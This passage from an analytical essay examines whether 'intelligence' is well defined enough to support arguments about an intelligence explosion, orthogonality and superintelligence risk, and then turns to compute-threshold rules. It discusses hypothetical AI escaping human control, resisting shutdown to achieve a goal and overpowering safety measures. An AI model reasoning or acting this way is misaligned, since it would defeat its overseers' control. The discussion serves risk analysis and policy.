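It is also enough for his argument if the link holds among machines of some particular type, rather than among all possible minds. This protects the argument from the objection that human abilities may correlate for reasons that do not apply to machines. Even a weak link may be enough, because a system with a great deal of G could build other systems that have H. In Chalmers's example, skill at design may not make a machine happy, but it might enable the machine to create happy ones.

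The substitution therefore works even for minds that can't be placed on a general scale of intelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call strange. A machine could be worse than a child at many things and still start an explosion in programming.

We still need a quantity after this substitution. Chalmers counts a set of numbers as a measure of a capacity if it puts systems in the right order, though he adds that we might also want the sizes of the numbers to mean something. We do need that, because relabelling systems at 100, 120 and 144 as 1, 1.5 and 1.75 keeps their order but makes the growth no longer proportionate. G must therefore have its own unit. Programming ability has such units, for example the time or money a system needs to write a program that passes a given test, but the ability to do philosophy probably does not.

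### Hanson's complaint about "betterness"

The economist Robin Hanson made fun of the intelligence explosion in a June 2011 blog post, "The Betterness Explosion". The post imagines that someone discovers a general theory of how to make things better, uses it to get better at making things better, and soon transforms the world. Nobody expects this to happen, because "better" covers countless improvements that have little to do with one another. Hanson thinks "intelligence" similarly sums up how good a mind is at many things, so there may be no single thing to improve. *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, a podcast episode with Hanson and Hanania, later returned to the phrase.

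Chalmers's substitution answers part of this complaint, because programming ability is far more specific than betterness. But Hanson could make the same complaint about programming, which includes finding bugs, choosing algorithms and working out what a customer wants. If each discovery improves only one of these skills, programming ability will grow roughly as it has so far, through a huge number of contributions from many people.

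Growth can still compound when there is no single thing to improve. Economies produce very different goods, and they have grown by a few per cent a year for generations, partly because better tools for making one product help people make others. The same could happen with a machine's skills. Suppose its skills at designing software and designing chips both start at 1, and each generation adds to each skill a tenth of the other's level. Both skills then grow by 10% per generation. If chip design stayed at 1, software skill would rise by a constant 0.1 per generation, and its growth would not compound. Compounding therefore depends on whether skills help one another, and one skill that fails to improve can hold back the rest.

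Hanson's complaint is most effective against the narrower claim of a "local" explosion. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of this scenario, in which a small team with one AI system and few resources finds a big innovation in the system's design and quickly improves it. If useful innovations are small and numerous, rivals will find many of them too, and no single team will get far ahead. Hanson agrees with Chalmers that our civilisation will probably have vastly greater mental capacities within centuries. He mainly doubts that one machine will reach them suddenly and alone.

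Which of them is right depends on how many skills a typical innovation improves. A faster chip speeds up nearly everything a language model does, and a better training method can help with both translation and mathematics. If a single underlying ability connects benchmark scores, as in Epoch AI's "deep" world, many innovations should improve many skills at once.

### Does the argument change the meaning of "intelligence"?

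An argument with true premises can still fail if a word changes meaning partway through. For example, feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, but it does not follow that no feathers are dark. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim that the usual argument about superintelligence makes this mistake.

Müller and Cannon say that when people predict that a superintelligence would escape our control, they imagine general intelligence, abilities like ours but greater. When people say that intelligence is compatible with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a goal that something else has set. Müller and Cannon accept each claim under its own sense of "intelligence" but deny that the two can be combined.

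If intelligence is general in both claims, Müller and Cannon doubt that any goal would survive. People can reflect on their goals and change them, and someone brought up to count grains of sand might well decide to stop. A mind that greatly exceeded ours in virtually all domains should be able to do the same. If intelligence is only instrumental, they doubt that the machine would be an existential threat. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could realise this would not also question whether winning at Go matters.

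James Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence* makes a similar charge against Bostrom's book but finds three meanings of intelligence: the ability to do most human mental tasks, a single quantity that can grow, and skill at prediction and planning. Fodor thinks a rapid explosion is likely only if intelligence is a single quantity. A machine would be likely to have the whole range of dangerous skills only if it could do most human mental tasks. It would be likely to keep an absurd goal, such as covering the universe in paperclips, only if it had nothing more than skill at prediction and planning, so no one meaning makes all three outcomes likely.

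Fodor is right that a bundle of abilities is not a single quantity, but several linked quantities can also compound, as in the example of software and chips. His point about goals is harder to answer. Human mental tasks include weighing moral dilemmas and thinking about what makes a life good, and he thinks it extraordinarily unlikely that a mind could excel at these and still care only about paperclips.

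Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine able to question its goal won't necessarily give it up. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips. Switching goals would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch.

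A machine whose goal is to make paperclips might change that goal under pressure. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that offers to make and protect 10¹⁷ paperclips if the first one agrees to care about ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the first one refuses. The paperclip machine would agree, because doing so would serve its goal of making paperclips. In Häggström's view, even this reasoning about goals is instrumental, so the whole argument needs only one meaning of "intelligence".

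He also separates understanding a statement from accepting it. An intelligent machine can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese and reject it. Similarly, a Go machine could fully understand what people mean when they say that killing is wrong without being moved by it.

A definition based on performance supports this reply. To outperform us at ethics, a machine would have to produce better arguments and predict more accurately what people would approve of after careful thought. It would not have to live by its conclusions, just as a historian can explain a religion better than most of its followers without believing in it. Fodor's doubt relies on the tendency of moral insight and moral motivation to go together in people, and we have little reason to assume they do so in machines.

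Cannon also invited criticism of the paper online. In the discussion that followed, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, one reader offered AIXItl as an example of a very intelligent agent with a fixed goal. This does not answer the charge because, as another participant pointed out, AIXI cannot think about its goals. People are better examples, such as the two another reader mentioned: the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who worked for years on Fermat's Last Theorem, and a Buddhist seeking Nirvana. Both have general intelligence, and they have kept to very different goals for a long time.

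A reader also questioned Müller and Cannon's premise that a superintelligence "would be out of human control". The reader pointed out that most people who worry about the risk say only that it *could* be, which is all that a risk requires. Müller and Cannon accepted that this might change the form of the argument.

Häggström allows one important exception. There might be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would be compelled to act on. Philosophers dispute every part of this, and even if it were all true, we might not be safe. Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality requires maximizing pleasure. A machine that followed it might replace human brains with matter arranged to feel more pleasure.

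There are also possibilities between "any goal" and "the one true goal". Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with suggesting that reflection might lead minds towards a limited number of stable goals. If so, the goals developers start with would still matter, but developers would have less freedom in choosing them than the orthogonality thesis implies.

None of these replies shows that a superintelligence would probably have harmful goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* rightly criticizes people for defending the modest claim that such goals are possible and then writing as though they had shown that such goals are likely. Estimating the likelihood requires evidence about how developers train AI systems and what goals the systems acquire, which no definition of intelligence can provide.

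### Predicting the win without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky has proposed a way to compare minds without a general scale. He calls an agent efficient relative to an observer, in a particular domain, if the observer cannot predict its mistakes. You may be sure that an efficient agent's estimate is slightly wrong, but you can't tell whether it is too high or too low. Similarly, you can't think of a plan that would serve its goals better than its own. Share prices are roughly like this for most of us, since we know that a price will change but can't reliably predict the direction.

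If m is the machine's estimate and x is the true value, then the machine is efficient relative to you when

E(x − m | what you know) = 0

Given everything you know, the machine's average error is zero. Suppose you expect a bridge to cost £100 million and the machine says £120 million. If you believe the machine is efficient relative to you at estimating building costs, you should adopt its figure rather than the midpoint of £110 million. If such midpoints were reliably closer to the real cost across many bridges, you would know something the machine had failed to use.

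Researchers can therefore test for relative efficiency by combining forecasts. In the earlier election example, the average of the human and machine forecasts beat both, so the machine was not efficient relative to someone who could see both forecasts. The "human obsolescence" definition that Genewein and colleagues considered requires something close to relative efficiency across virtually all tasks.

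The idea also explains why we can predict that a better chess player will win without knowing which moves they will make. If you could always predict the next move of the strongest chess program, you could play as well as it does by making the moves you predicted. So a weaker player can't always predict the program's moves. But unpredictability alone is no reason to expect a win, since you also can't predict the moves of someone who chooses them by rolling dice, and you would expect to beat that person. You expect the program to win because you know its goal and know that it is very good at achieving it.

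This suggests that if a machine is efficient relative to you, you should not rely on a safety measure that works only as long as the machine overlooks an opportunity you have noticed. It also weakens the objection that nobody can describe exactly how a superintelligence would defeat us, because a chess beginner can expect to lose to a grandmaster without being able to describe how.

The prediction has limits, though. Skill helps only if a win is possible, and no mind can force a win at noughts and crosses against a competent adult. We also have to know the goal. A parent playing chess with a small child may lose on purpose, and anyone who assumed the parent wanted to win would predict the wrong result. We have records of thousands of games played by chess programs, but none of contests between superintelligent machines and governments.

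A superhuman machine may also fail to be efficient. KataGo is not efficient at Go relative to an amateur who knows the ring trick, because that amateur can predict a mistake it will make. If advanced AI systems keep strange weaknesses, some people may predict some of their errors, even when the systems are far ahead of everyone by ordinary measures. We can use relative efficiency to work out what to expect from a machine without such weaknesses, but we need other evidence to know whether a particular machine has any.

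Efficiency also doesn't measure how far one system's ability exceeds another's. Two chess programs can both be efficient relative to a beginner even if one would beat the other in every game. Someone deciding whether to trust a machine's estimate over their own doesn't need that measure, but without it the "far" in "far beyond the human level" is undefined.

### Dangers that nobody can define

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think people can reason about superintelligence without a precise definition. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the book's online material, points out that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the past thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. Something about human brains explains this difference, whatever scientists eventually call it. A machine that took over the Earth's surface would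 kill us even if philosophers were still arguing about whether it was intelligent, just as a forest fire burns people caught in it whether or not they understand combustion.

Yudkowsky and Soares also note that people made fire long before they understood its chemistry, and that developers can similarly build intelligent machines without knowing what intelligence is. They recommend treating the word "intelligence" as a label for a natural phenomenon we do not yet understand well.

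This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the lack of a definition that there is no danger, but it helps less in deciding what to do. In the nineteenth century many doctors blamed cholera on bad air. Cholera killed people regardless of what doctors believed, but a town that fought smells while its residents drank contaminated water left the cause of the disease in place. To prevent a danger, people need to know enough about it to recognise its causes, even if they can't define it exactly.

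The comparison with chimpanzees shows that humans have something chimpanzees lack, but not that a machine could have much more of it. Deutsch would say that what sets us apart is the ability to understand anything that can be understood, and that this ability has no higher level. To argue from "humans are far ahead of chimpanzees" to "machines could be far ahead of humans", we need some idea of what is increasing.

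Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, regardless of how a system does it. This rough definition is based on performance, and it may be all their argument needs. Someone who expects machines to do scientific research thousands of times faster than the best scientists can discuss the consequences without deciding whether the machines are truly intelligent.

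### Rules that must draw a line

A law against building superintelligence needs more precision than a warning about it, because officials must be able to tell in advance whether a project breaks the law. Nobody can test whether a system meets the definition in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* until the system exists, which would be too late if the warnings are right. Executive Order 14434 gives "Super Intelligence" such a broad meaning that a ban using it would cover spam filters.

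People who draft rules therefore often use a stand-in that officials can measure beforehand, the amount of computation used to train a system. In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic additions and multiplications) and set a lower limit of 10²³ for further training of an existing model. To enforce these limits, it would track the specialised chips that such training requires.

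Inspectors can estimate the figure from a project's design. For a typical language model, the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 90 billion parameters that learns from 1.8 trillion tokens needs about 9.7 × 10²³ operations, just under the limit.

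Inspectors can also estimate it from the hardware, without any theory of intelligence. The draft exempts clusters of up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or their equivalent. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 16 of them would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

The limit does not mark the point at which AI becomes superintelligent. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. That is 20 times the limit, and hardly anyone would call GPT-4 a superintelligence. A low limit makes sense if nobody knows where the danger begins, because it leaves a margin for error. The less precisely we can define the danger, the larger this margin has to be, and the more harmless systems the rule will prohibit.

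Computation is also only loosely related to ability, and the relationship changes as methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, a system that needs 10²⁶ operations today would come under the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years. MIRI's draft would therefore restrict research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, as well as the size of training runs. But research is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips, and officials would again have to decide what counts as progress towards superintelligence.

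A limit on training also doesn't cover what happens afterwards. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's harness than with the standard one, although its training was the same. Developers can also run thousands of copies of a model together, give it more time to think, or use a large model's answers to train a smaller one. None of this adds to the count for the original training run.

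The stand-in can also include systems that lack the skills the argument about power depends on. A very large program that only forecasts the weather could exceed the limit without being able to write a sentence or deceive anyone. Two systems with the same amount of training could differ completely in those skills.

The European Union's AI Act uses computation more flexibly. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, and places extra duties on the developer. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission can also apply the label to models below the threshold. Officials can therefore correct both kinds of mistake, but only if they can judge what a model can do.

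They could make that judgement by testing for particular skills, such as hacking or AI research, and would not need to measure intelligence as a whole. For a model that does not exist yet, they would have to rely on the amount of computation its training would use, or have developers pause training so that testers could examine the unfinished model.
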